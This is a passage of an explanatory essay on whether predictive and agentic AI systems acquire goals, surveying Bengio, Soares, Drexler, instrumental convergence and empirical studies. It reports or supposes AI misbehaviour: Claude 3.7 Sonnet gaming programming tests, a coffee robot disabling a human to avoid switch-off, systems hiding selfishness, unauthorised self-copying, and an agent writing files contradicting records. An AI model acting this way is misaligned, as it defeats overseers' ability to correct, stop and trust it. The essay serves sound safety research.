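which is about 0.10 for 2 per cent and 0.69 for 50 per cent. If training scores the predictor on what happens next, it will push the predictor towards saying 2 per cent, and so towards influencing the bank's customers.

The predictor's loss is lower when the outcome is more certain, whether or not that outcome is safe. If the two self-fulfilling announcements of the chance of a bank run were 5 per cent and 99 per cent, the expected losses would be about 0.20 and 0.06, so the predictor would do better by announcing 99 per cent and causing the run. Training for accuracy alone can therefore produce something that works like a goal, although nobody wanted it and the predictor started with no preference about banks.

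Training puts pressure on a predictor to acquire goals only if its answers affect what it is scored on. A model that learns from a fixed set of recordings can't change them. However, Bengio warns in his 2025 talk that isolating the model from the world during training is not enough if the training takes account of the model's expected future errors. For example, biased forecasts might persuade engineers to give the model more computing power, which would make its later forecasts more accurate.

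Fornasiere and colleagues adapt a remedy from earlier work on AI oracles, systems that only answer questions. During training, they ask the predictor how likely a bank run would be if it announced a chance of 2, 10 or 50 per cent, regardless of what it actually announces. An accurate predictor might answer 2, 5 and 50 per cent respectively. Because each answer is about a fixed announcement, training doesn't reward the predictor for making one announcement come true instead of another.

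An ordinary program outside the predictor then chooses what to announce. It looks for a number q such that

q = the chance of a run if the predictor announces q.

A forecast of 10 per cent fails this test, because announcing it would make the chance 5 per cent. Forecasts of 2 and 50 per cent both pass, so somebody has to write a rule for choosing between them. Fornasiere and colleagues mention picking the forecast that commits least about the future, which would naturally mean 50 per cent. Bengio and colleagues allow a rule that prefers the forecast with less predicted harm, which would mean 2 per cent. Whichever rule people write will influence the bank, but at least others can read it and object.

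Sometimes any forecast will be wrong once it is announced. For example, drivers might avoid a road when the forecast chance of a jam is above 50 per cent and crowd onto it otherwise. In such cases, Bengio and colleagues would have the program announce a figure whose error is about as small as possible.

The remedy works only if the predictor answers these what-if questions accurately, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. The bank's customers hear one announcement, so nobody observes what they would have done after a different one, and the predictor has to infer it from other cases. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up toy situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data, but bank customers may not behave like people in a toy experiment. Errors could also bring the steering back. If the predictor wrongly said that announcing 2 per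 cent would lead to a 20 per cent chance of a run, 50 would be the only one of the three numbers to pass the test, and the program would announce it.

### Learning from text that agents wrote

Ordinary language models learn to continue text without LawZero's distinction between a claim and the fact that somebody made it. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio points out that people wrote this text in pursuit of goals, so the patterns a model learns from it include the pursuit of those goals. The text also includes stories about machines with goals.

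A model can predict the rest of a document better if it infers what the writer wants. Suppose a model is trained on descriptions of houses, half written by sellers and half by surveyors. If a description opens with "charming", the writer is probably a seller, so the model should predict more praise and no mention of damp. Jacob Andreas points out in *Language Models as Agent Models* that the writers in the training data contradict each other, so a model of all of them need not have coherent beliefs or aims, even if it represents the beliefs and aims of whichever writer it is predicting.

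Andreas cites a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict Amazon reviews one character at a time. One unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer was pleased. By fixing its value, the researchers could make the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. The unit affected the text much as a customer's opinion affects a real review, although the network had no experience of the products.

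In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. Their example is twenty questions, in which a player thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot in that role may answer as if it had chosen an object without ever having done so. If the user regenerates the reply that reveals the object, the chatbot may name a different one that also fits its earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues warn that a chatbot playing a character with a survival instinct could still do at least as much harm as a frightened person if it had the means to act.

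Drexler expects AI to act mainly in response to requests, but he accepts that models learn human patterns of behaviour and that context can activate these patterns. A model with no standing goal might therefore act like a jealous colleague if its prompt reads like the start of a story about one.

A system can predict how someone will pursue a goal without having that goal itself. Suppose a model can predict the chess moves of both grandmasters and beginners. If it is accurate, it will continue the record of a beginner's game with a beginner's blunders, even if it could find better moves. Its output depends on what the player would probably do rather than on what would win. If it kept playing better than the record warranted, that would be some evidence that it had a goal of its own.

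A scaffold can change this by turning predictions into actions. Suppose a prompt describes a determined engineer who has to repair a server, and the scaffold runs every command that the model predicts she would type. When a command fails, the model predicts that she will try another, and the scaffold runs that one too. The agent keeps trying to repair the server, so it has a goal, even though the model only predicts. With the same model, the agent might stop after two attempts if the prompt described an engineer who gives up easily. Bengio says that when he writes that such systems "seek" or "try" things, he is describing a mechanism and making no claim about consciousness.

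Imitation gives some support to the claim that a system trained only to predict acquires goals. By learning to predict human text, a model can learn to act out goals that its developers never chose, including self-preservation. But these goals come from what people wrote and are brought out by the prompt. They don't come from the accuracy of the world model. A network that learned just as much about fires from temperature readings would have no goals to imitate.

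### Planners inside predictors

Some critics expect a sufficiently strong predictor to do more than imitate. To forecast a grandmaster's next move, a network may have to search for good moves itself. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, described how training could produce such a search inside a network, with an objective that differs from the one the developers used in training. Yudkowsky argued in "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators" (2023) that predicting text can also take more intelligence than writing it. If a document gives the product of two large primes and then the primes themselves, the author only had to multiply, but a perfect predictor would have to factor the product. Training for prediction therefore continues to reward greater ability after a model reaches the level of the people it learned from.

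A predictor can run a search without having a goal in the outside world. A network that predicts a grandmaster's moves, for example, can search for the best one and use the result only to assign a probability. The search would serve a further goal if the network began to choose its forecasts for their effects. Suppose part of the network distorts this week's forecast to make next week's easier. The distortion increases this week's error. If training gives no credit for next week's improvement, it will weaken that part of the network.

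This reply is less reassuring about rare distortions. Suppose a predictor assigns a probability of 1 per cent when the correct figure is 50, but only on one question in a million. Each such error adds about 1.6 to the expected loss on that question, but less than two millionths to the average over all questions, so training might barely correct it. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to give substantial weight to questions about harm, so that errors on them raise the average loss more.

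Something would still have to make the network distort those particular answers. Critics can argue that a network good enough to model planners may come to contain a planner with aims of its own. If that happens often, C in the theorem is large. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking this by comparing Predictors with the same training error to see whether anything that training responds to, such as the size of the adjustments to the weights, also predicts which of them are dangerous. They would also have the system state the assumptions behind its forecasts in sentences that people can inspect, though they concede that the network might hold beliefs that never appear in those sentences.

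## Whether skill at long tasks requires wanting

The competence claim is about machines that do the work themselves, unlike LawZero's Predictor, which would only answer questions and leave people to act on the answers. Suppose an AI agent has three months to get a new kitchen fitted. The supplier goes bankrupt in the second week, the plumber falls ill in the fifth, and the old floor turns out to be rotten. If the agent still delivers the kitchen, it must have kept aiming at the same result after each setback. According to the competence claim, this is already a kind of wanting, so no machine can be good at such jobs without wanting something.

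### Steering past obstacles

Soares defended the claim in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023). Some people had pointed out that language models did not seem to want much, and asked when those who expected AI to have goals would change their minds. Soares replied that the models of the time were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that their lack of wanting and their weakness at long tasks were more or less the same fact. He uses "want" in a behavioural sense, without making any claim about feelings. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. Nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out an orange, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself back in.

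A calculation with invented numbers shows why long tasks need this ability. Suppose the kitchen takes 100 steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of going as expected. An agent that follows a fixed list and can't recover from surprises has about a 0.6 per cent chance of finishing (0.95¹⁰⁰). If it can find another way nine times out of ten when a step goes wrong, it fails at only 0.5 per cent of steps, and its chance of finishing rises to about 61 per cent (0.995¹⁰⁰). Programmers could not practically write a response to every surprise in advance, because 100 steps that can each go two ways make 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories.

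Yudkowsky and Soares describe such steering as a matter of degree in *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A thermostat steers the temperature, but if its thermometer sticks at a low reading, it will keep running the heater without detecting the fault. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp leave a cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she went in to inspect it. He reported moving the cricket a few inches away 40 times. Each time, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. A wasp in another colony took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds.

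They also compare a driver who has memorised a list of turns with one who has learned the street map and can plot a route between new points. In their view, evolution kept producing animals that act as though they want things because general strategies, like the second driver's, overcome more obstacles. They expect training to push AI in the same direction.

But a model of the world does not by itself supply a goal. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the second driver's skill combines a world model, a search for plans and something that evaluates outcomes. They infer wanting from what a machine gets done, not from how well it understands, so a machine that understands the world well but never acts is not a counterexample to their claim. The claim also concerns only tasks with surprises, so a dishwasher is not a counterexample either. It can run for two hours without steering towards anything because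 its makers foresaw nearly everything that happens inside it.

Fortnow objects in *Computers Don't Want* that a computer only follows simple instructions, and that we shouldn't take our inability to understand a complicated program as evidence that it has desires. This is a fair warning against attributing inner drives to machines, but it does not affect the behavioural claim, because an agent that follows instructions at every step could still get the kitchen fitted after the supplier went bankrupt.

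### From one task to a standing goal

So far, the agent pursues a kitchen because somebody asked for one. This is much less than having a standing goal of its own, which it would pursue across different tasks and even when it had none. Soares also thinks that the target a system ends up pursuing need not be the one its developers trained it on or the one its users ask for. This second claim would help to close the gap, though he says he gives even less argument for it.

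His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but what early humans wanted was things like good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, which happened to lead to descendants at the time. An observer might have concluded that they wanted descendants, but the invention of birth control revealed the difference. Similarly, training that rewards finished kitchens might produce an agent that pursues various other things that went along with finished kitchens during training. By then the agent would be good at getting past obstacles, and it would treat a person trying to switch it off as an obstacle.

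*If Anyone Builds It* also cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2025. It sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the problem, although neither its users nor Anthropic's engineers wanted this. Yudkowsky and Soares blame training methods that reward undetected cheating. The example supports the claim that training can instil the wrong target. It is weaker evidence of a standing goal, because the model was cheating on tasks that people had given it.

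The comparison with evolution is also imperfect, because hunger and friendship matter throughout a human life, whereas developers train a model on many tasks with different goals. A model that pursued one task's goal in all the others would do badly. But a model that always wanted a high score, or the approval of whoever grades its work, could do well at every task. During training, it might behave just like a model that adopts whatever goal it is given. Their behavior would differ only when there was a way to get the score or approval without doing the task.

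Critics of Soares say he uses "want" in two senses. Suppose an agent is managing a kitchen renovation, and halfway through the owner decides she would rather have a new bathroom. If the agent's goal is to finish the kitchen, her message is an obstacle. If its goal is to carry out her current instructions, it will cancel the cupboards and call a tiler. Either agent could cope equally well with a supplier going bankrupt, so we cannot infer from its skill at the job which goal it has. But the danger Soares describes depends on which goal it has.

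The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the word "goal" causes confusion. In *What Does AI Want?*, he distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which persist across contexts and come with a deep impulse towards self-preservation, from the narrow, context-dependent goals of digital systems. He thinks language models have only the narrow kind and do nothing until somebody asks them something. But some goals could fall between the two. For example, a learned desire for approval could operate in many contexts, although nobody programmed it and it involves no instinct for survival.

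Boudry also discusses a dispute between Séb Krier of Google and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The forecasters defend talk of AI "drives" because it helps them predict what models do. As Boudry reads him, Krier doubts that the drives of any one system fit together well enough to make it a single agent. Both could be right, since a description can help predict behaviour in one setting but not in another.

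### The argument from evolution

Steven Pinker argues in Popular Science that people who expect intelligent machines to seize power are confusing intelligence with motivation. He says the two come together in humans because natural selection is competitive, so our reasoning serves goals such as beating rivals and gathering resources. A designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos of Al Capp's comic strip, ingenious creatures that barbecue themselves for people to eat. Zador and LeCun similarly compare intelligence in Scientific American to horns, which help an animal fight but do not make it want to. They also note that orangutans are very intelligent and largely solitary, and that the females do not seek dominance.

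These arguments work well against the idea that a clever machine would want power for its own sake, but they don't show that a machine could do difficult work without any goal. Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and Zador and LeCun define it as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of one. Both definitions assume a goal without specifying where it comes from. Soares could agree with nearly all of this, because he doesn't think machines would inherit our particular desires.

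Drexler's *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) gives a more detailed version of the argument by comparing what evolution and AI development select. Evolution selects whole organisms, which must survive to pass on their genes, so all of an animal's mental abilities evolved to serve survival and reproduction. AI developers select weights that reduce the training error, network designs that learn efficiently, and data that lead to useful behaviour. None of these criteria rewards a particular system for continuing to exist. Even a failed version of a network contributes to the next one, because the training algorithm uses its errors to adjust the weights.

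According to Drexler, AI systems have responsive agency by default, meaning that they work on a task when somebody gives them one. Long projects may need lasting records and skills, but he argues that they do not need a lasting self with a drive to preserve itself. For example, many copies of a system can share what each has learned, and a developer can delete any one copy without losing that knowledge.

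Drexler also describes how responsive systems could carry out very large projects. Some models would draft plans, others would evaluate them, and people would choose among them. Further models would carry out parts of the chosen plan with limited authority and resources, while others monitored the results. When the plumber fell ill, this arrangement would report the problem and offer the owner three ways to proceed. The people and machines together would still steer towards a finished kitchen, so Soares's behavioural claim would apply to them as a whole, as it does to Carlsmith's automated executive. But the owner would be one of the parts keeping the project on course. Whether people would accept the delay of waiting for the owner's decision is a separate, economic question.

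An evolutionary account of animals has to explain why they have targets at all and why survival is so prominent among them. Soares is addressing the first question and Drexler mostly the second, so much of what they say is compatible. Drexler accepts that some systems may come to pursue goals or protect themselves because of reinforcement learning, imitation of people, their design or economic pressure. He calls this contingent agency, and thinks developers and regulators can address it because it depends on particular conditions. He points out that a system trained to win a game has not been trained to want to play often, or at all. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether training on long tasks is one of the conditions that produce lasting goals.

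### Whether AI systems face natural selection

If AI systems competed to survive, Drexler's comparison with evolution would no longer be reassuring. In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems already meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and their descendants must inherit those differences. AI systems differ, companies keep and copy the successful ones, and new systems resemble old ones. Hendrycks concluded that the most selfish systems would tend to win.

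In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that sheepdogs and dairy cows meet Lewontin's conditions too. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, often by killing the aggressive ones or not letting them breed. The traits that selection favours depend on who controls reproduction, and at present companies decide which AI systems to build, copy and release. AI development also differs from ordinary evolution because ideas spread between competing lines and engineers make large changes on purpose. Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domesticated systems would be safe, since an army could breed AI for killing.

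Hendrycks and others have suggested that a selfish system might hide its selfishness to survive this selection. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would already have to be selfish, so the suggestion can't explain how selfishness arises. This reply works against an explanation based on selection alone, but not if the system acquired its goals in some other way, such as through training on long tasks. Boudry and Friederich say they are not ruling out such cases.

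Domestication can also produce drives that persist when there is no task. A border collie with no sheep to herd may try to herd children, because generations of shepherds selected dogs keen to herd. If persistence makes AI agents more useful, developers may select for it in the same way. But the shepherds started with an animal that already had a wolf's instinct to chase, and a neural network has no such history.

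Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human control. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish this "ecosystem" scenario from a "breeder" scenario in which people control reproduction. Boudry has argued that all AI systems so far are fully domesticated. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and his co-authors say that breeding can also go wrong, because people can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour and may miss rare failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation, though they accept that this ability did not come from evolution. Boudry responds that people bred dogs for thousands of years without understanding genetics, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Neither side claims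 that natural selection has already given AI systems a survival instinct.

### Fetching the coffee

A machine might try to preserve itself without having an instinct for self-preservation. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems will have a strong drive to preserve themselves unless their makers explicitly design them not to, because continuing to exist helps with almost any goal. Nick Bostrom generalised this into his thesis of instrumental convergence, which also covers acquiring resources and keeping one's goals unchanged.

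In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell defended the idea in an online argument with LeCun, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. Russell described a tiny mathematical world in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot can press a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a switch-off is 1 per cent, the robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. The robot will therefore press the button, although nobody has given it a fear of death or a desire for power.

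LeCun replied that the robot's reason to stay on disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and that designers would have to be remarkably stupid to leave out safeguards. Who would build a car without brakes? Russell's own example shows how a safeguard could work. If pressing the button costs the robot c, it will press only when

p > c,

where p is the chance that the human would otherwise switch it off before it finishes. A cost of 0.02 is enough to stop it when p is 0.01.

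But p grows with the length of the task. If the chance of a switch-off is 1 per cent in each hour, p is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, over a 100-hour task. The same penalty of 0.02 would then be far too small, so a safeguard that works for the coffee task may fail for the kitchen task. A penalty above 1 would always be enough in this simple model, but it would apply only to the actions that designers had thought of. Zador suggested that a very powerful robot could protect its off switch with a force field instead of killing anyone. Russell replied that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off.

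Russell's real-world example was Facebook, which had chosen posts to maximise clicks. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped doing so years earlier, and Russell answered that it had to stop because it had chosen the wrong objective. Bengio, who was moderating, concluded that they disagreed mainly about whether people can reliably give machines the right values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell would not accept even a 0.1 per cent risk of failure. According to *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, few people changed their minds and the exchange could confuse a newcomer.

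All these arguments start from a robot that pursues a goal. Drexler says that people often forget this condition and apply instrumental convergence to any sufficiently intelligent system. But a system can reason about a goal without acting on it. For example, a chatbot can explain why the coffee robot would press the button without needing to press one itself.

Drexler's answer holds for systems that only advise, but it is weaker for an agent with a single task. The coffee robot's goal came from a person and would end with the delivery, yet the robot still had a reason to press the button. An agent is safer in this respect if its goal is to do what its owner currently wants within the limits she has set, because a request to stop then changes what counts as success. In either case, instrumental convergence doesn't explain where a machine's first goal comes from.

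### The money pump

Coherence arguments seem to supply the missing goal. According to these arguments, an agent will waste its resources unless it behaves as though it is maximising some consistent measure of value. On this reasoning, very capable systems will behave like agents with goals because they don't waste resources.

Suppose a trader owns A. He prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and will pay 1 unit for any swap that gets him something he prefers. He pays 1 to swap A for B, another to swap B for C, and a third to swap C for A. He now owns A again and is 3 units poorer. If he began with 30 units, he will have none after ten rounds. Philosophers call this a money pump. No scores for the three items could represent his preferences, because B's score would have to be higher than A's, C's higher than B's, and A's higher than C's.

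The trader can escape by reversing any one of his preferences. If he comes to prefer C to A, his favourite is C. If he instead comes to prefer B to C, his favourite is B, and if he comes to prefer A to B, it is A. Each change would make him consistent and protect him equally well, so consistency doesn't determine what he should want.

The argument also doesn't apply to a machine that has no preferences among A, B and C, such as one that just forecasts what each would sell for tomorrow. Nobody can pump money out of it, because it has no reason to accept a swap, let alone to pay for one. The best-known theorem in this area, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s, assumes an agent that can already rank every pair of options. It shows that if the agent's rankings meet certain conditions, one can describe its choices as maximising expected utility, the average score of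 the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. It does not show that intelligence produces these rankings.

In "Coherence Arguments Do Not Entail Goal-Directed Behavior" (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah raised the further problem that any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. A robot that only twitches is coherent if we give a score of 1 to every history of the world in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 to every other. Yet this robot wouldn't steer towards anything in Soares's sense. Coherence leads to the kind of goal that worries people only if we also assume that the system's preferences are about results in the world.

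The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in "There Are No Coherence Theorems" (2023) that an agent can avoid waste without being able to compare all its options. Suppose the kitchen agent prefers an oak worktop with free delivery to the same worktop without it, but has no preference between granite and either of them. It might swap oak with free delivery for granite, and then granite for oak without free delivery, ending up with something worse than it started with. It can prevent this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. It would then refuse the second swap, but would still have no preference between oak and granite.

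In "Coherence Arguments Imply a Force for Goal-Directed Behavior" (2021), Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, accepts that coherence does not logically require goals but argues that it still creates pressure towards them. A system with inconsistent preferences does worse by its own standards, so if it can reflect on itself and change, it has a reason to make them consistent. Its developers may have the same reason. If the kitchen agent paid to switch from oak to granite to steel and back to oak, they would try to train it not to.

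Grace's argument gives the competence claim some support, because an agent in the middle of a long task already has something like preferences. If the task is to install a kitchen, the pressure she describes could make the agent pursue that goal more single-mindedly. But her argument gives no reason to expect preferences in a predictor that never had any, and even if the agent's preferences about the kitchen become consistent, they might not last beyond the job.

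### What longer tasks can settle

When Soares wrote his essay, he could say that language models seemed to want so little because they were bad at long tasks. That explanation is much harder to give now. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

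*If Anyone Builds It* cites METR's measurements as a sign that AI will take more initiative, since a longer task leaves more for the system to decide. This inference is reasonable for initiative in choosing means. An agent that finishes a day's programming has usually dealt with errors that nobody foresaw, so it wants the result in Soares's behavioural sense. The growth in task length therefore refutes the view that language models could never keep to an aim for long. It is weaker evidence for Soares's theory, because he defined wanting so that success at long and surprising tasks would nearly guarantee it, and he says himself that the connection seems almost tautological.

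The figures can't show whether models have standing goals. METR supplies each task, and the score depends on whether the model completes it. The time horizon is based on how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works, and a model may finish in 20 minutes what takes a person a day. An agent that would stop ordering cupboards when the owner changed her mind could have the same time horizon as one that would secretly keep ordering them.

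## What tests of present AI systems show

A model may fail one of METR's tasks because it lacks an ability or because it does not fully use an ability it has. The time horizon does not distinguish between these cases, but *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that does.

### Pursuing a goal that somebody else set

Everitt's team define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. In one of their tasks, a model must build the tallest tower it can from two of the available blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each reading is typically off by several per cent, so a careful builder would measure each block more than once.

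In a separate task, the researchers ask the model only to find the height of one block, which shows how well it can measure. They then simulate the towers it would build if it measured equally well during the larger task. The score is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the average height of the towers the model builds, R* is the average if it made full use of its abilities, and R₀ is the average for blocks picked at random.

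Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose one model measures well enough to average 16.8 centimetres but averages only 16.2. Its score is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. Another model measures poorly and could average only 16.0, but it averages 15.9, so its score is 0.9/1.0, or 0.9. The second model scores higher despite building shorter towers because it comes closer to the best it could do.

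The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on this task and three others, running each model 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at carrying out a building plan when that was its whole task, but did no better than the other models when it also had to make the plan.

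The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Goal-directedness was not closely related to ability. This counts against the idea that a system pursues its goals more fully as it becomes more able, but it doesn't refute the competence claim, which is about long tasks full of surprises. The four tasks were short and all involved blocks, and the models date from early 2025 or before. Everitt and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's responses.

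The score covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to finish quickly or keep its answers short, and such a model would stop measuring early. A low score could therefore mean that the model was also pursuing another goal.

In 2026, Arghal and colleagues found signs of such a competing influence. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move one square at a time through a grid towards a goal square. Rotating or mirroring the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 trials.

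The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of trials, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. The researchers suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This gives the training claim a little support, because training seems to have produced a tendency to pursue something nobody had asked for. But the tendency was weak, and the model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of trials.

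### Preferences that nobody assigned

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that nobody had assigned to language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

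One sign of incoherence is a cycle of preferences, like that of the trader in the money pump. A model that chose by tossing a coin would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models did so in less than 1 per cent.

The researchers also gave each outcome x an average score μₓ and a variance σₓ², which measures how much the score varies from one choice to the next. The predicted probability that a model prefers x to y is

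Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ(t) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below t. If the average scores are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to some of a model's choices predicted its other choices better in larger models. Larger models also more often gave their top-scoring outcome when they answered in their own words, and the largest did so over 60 per cent of the time.

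Some of the preferences were ones no developer would want. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives, and that its own wellbeing was worth more than a middle-class American's. Larger models also tended to disfavour outcomes in which their preferences would later be reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that present models resist such changes. They conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense, which would strongly support the training claim.

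One objection is that the answers depend on how researchers ask. Mazeika's team presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. If a model always chooses the parrot when it comes first and half the time when it comes second, the combined figure is 75 per cent. That figure reflects a tendency to choose whatever comes first as well as any preference for parrots, but it looks like a moderate preference for parrots alone.

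*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' judgements change with the order and wording of the options, and proposes that a model's repeated choices come from several rankings instead of one. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) makes a similar point about the dollar values that models assign to things. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) notes that how consistent a model's values appear depends strongly on how it is asked, and that its stated values often differ from those its choices reveal. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) tests for such differences by comparing a model's answer to a general question, such as whether pay should depend on the value an employee adds, with its choices in concrete situations.

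However, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that the coherence Mazeika's team found survived translation into seven languages, rephrasing and the addition of unrelated text. The paper itself argues that a model's preferences change with the setting in which people deploy it. Both can be true, because a model could have one coherent ranking as a tutor and a different one as a sales assistant. But if its ranking changes with its role, the ranking is harder to regard as a standing goal.

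Another objection is that a preference may have no effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the main finding with seven newer models. The fitted scores predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing. They then asked the same models to write essays, summarise grant proposals, report on technical incidents and translate from Chinese. In each prompt, they told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text was selected as the best. The outcome was sometimes one the model had ranked high and sometimes one it had ranked low. A panel of language models compared the texts without knowing which outcome was at stake.

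| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first text |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" against "skilled" as a description of the writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

In the first comparison, across 8,400 pairs of prompts, the result was indistinguishable from chance. The second comparison shows that the models could write better, but the prospect of an outcome they had ranked high did not lead them to do so. This experiment is the strongest evidence so far against treating the models' coherent preferences as goals.

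This evidence is not conclusive, though. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, and someone who would rather save more lives in a hypothetical case may not write a better essay for such a prize. Outcomes also mattered in the last comparison, where the models wrote worse texts when success would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the worse texts may reflect training in what to refuse. They also cite a study in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

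### Left without a task

The models in these experiments were all responding to a question or a task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents neither. He ran six models three times each. In each run, a program called the model ten times and passed it the notes it had written to itself on the previous call. The model could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who usually wrote only in reply.

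OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 took up projects in all six of their runs. In one, o3 read about ant colonies, proposed an algorithm in which simulated ants also leave trails that repel other ants, wrote a program to test it, and found four bugs by working through the code without running it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophical questions about its own nature in all three of its runs. Other agents ran experiments on themselves; Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted what it would do first in the next cycle and was wrong. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue after its session ended.

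Szeider had already decided that the models would explore something, so their behavior only looks like the highest grade of initiative, in which a system sets its own ends. He wrote the loop that kept calling the model, so the models did not start unprompted. His opening instruction also described the agent as designed for continuous exploration and told it that "you must proactively choose what to explore". An agent that picks a topic after reading this is like a pupil told to write an essay on a subject of her choice.

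The differences between models show that training gives them different tendencies, which gives the training claim limited support. Szeider thinks these tendencies most likely reflect the human text the models were trained on. Three runs of each model are not enough to tell how far the tendencies would persist under a different instruction.

A much larger study, *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), found less activity. It gave ten models the working files of four imaginary public services, including a hospital planning its wards and a city dividing up a budget. The files contained unfinished business, such as decisions awaiting review and gaps in the records. Only the agent could change its workspace, so no new event could have prompted it to act. Each run lasted up to 50 turns. In 1,800 of the 2,400 main runs, the opening prompt was open-ended, such as "Do what you want". In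 the other 600, it asked for a short summary of the files. The researchers later added 600 runs in which the prompt vaguely asked the agent to see what needed doing.

| Opening prompt | Runs in which the agent read the service's records | Runs in which it wrote something or set itself a task |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 96.9% | 18.7% |
| Vague request (nine models) | 90% | 19% |
| Explicit request for a summary | 50.0% | 86.0% |

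In 80.3 per cent of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote no file and kept going, mostly reading, until it reached the turn or time limit. In about a third it said that it needed an instruction. The models that mentioned the unfinished business most often were among the least likely to act on it. This is close to the case that the inference is about, because the agents took in enough of their surroundings to identify what needed attention and were able to act on it, but usually did not.

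The result counts against the training claim if that claim covers all models that understand something of their surroundings. But most of the ten were small or old by 2026, and noticing a gap in a table shows only modest understanding. The models also varied widely. Apertus, a small open model, produced something in 90 per cent of its open-ended runs, although much of it was empty or generic text. In the runs with the vague request, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4, which was no longer available to the researchers. It worked on the unfinished business in 87 per cent of its runs, and in 35 per cent it wrote at least one file that contradicted the records. If other capable models behave similarly, passivity may be a feature of weaker models.

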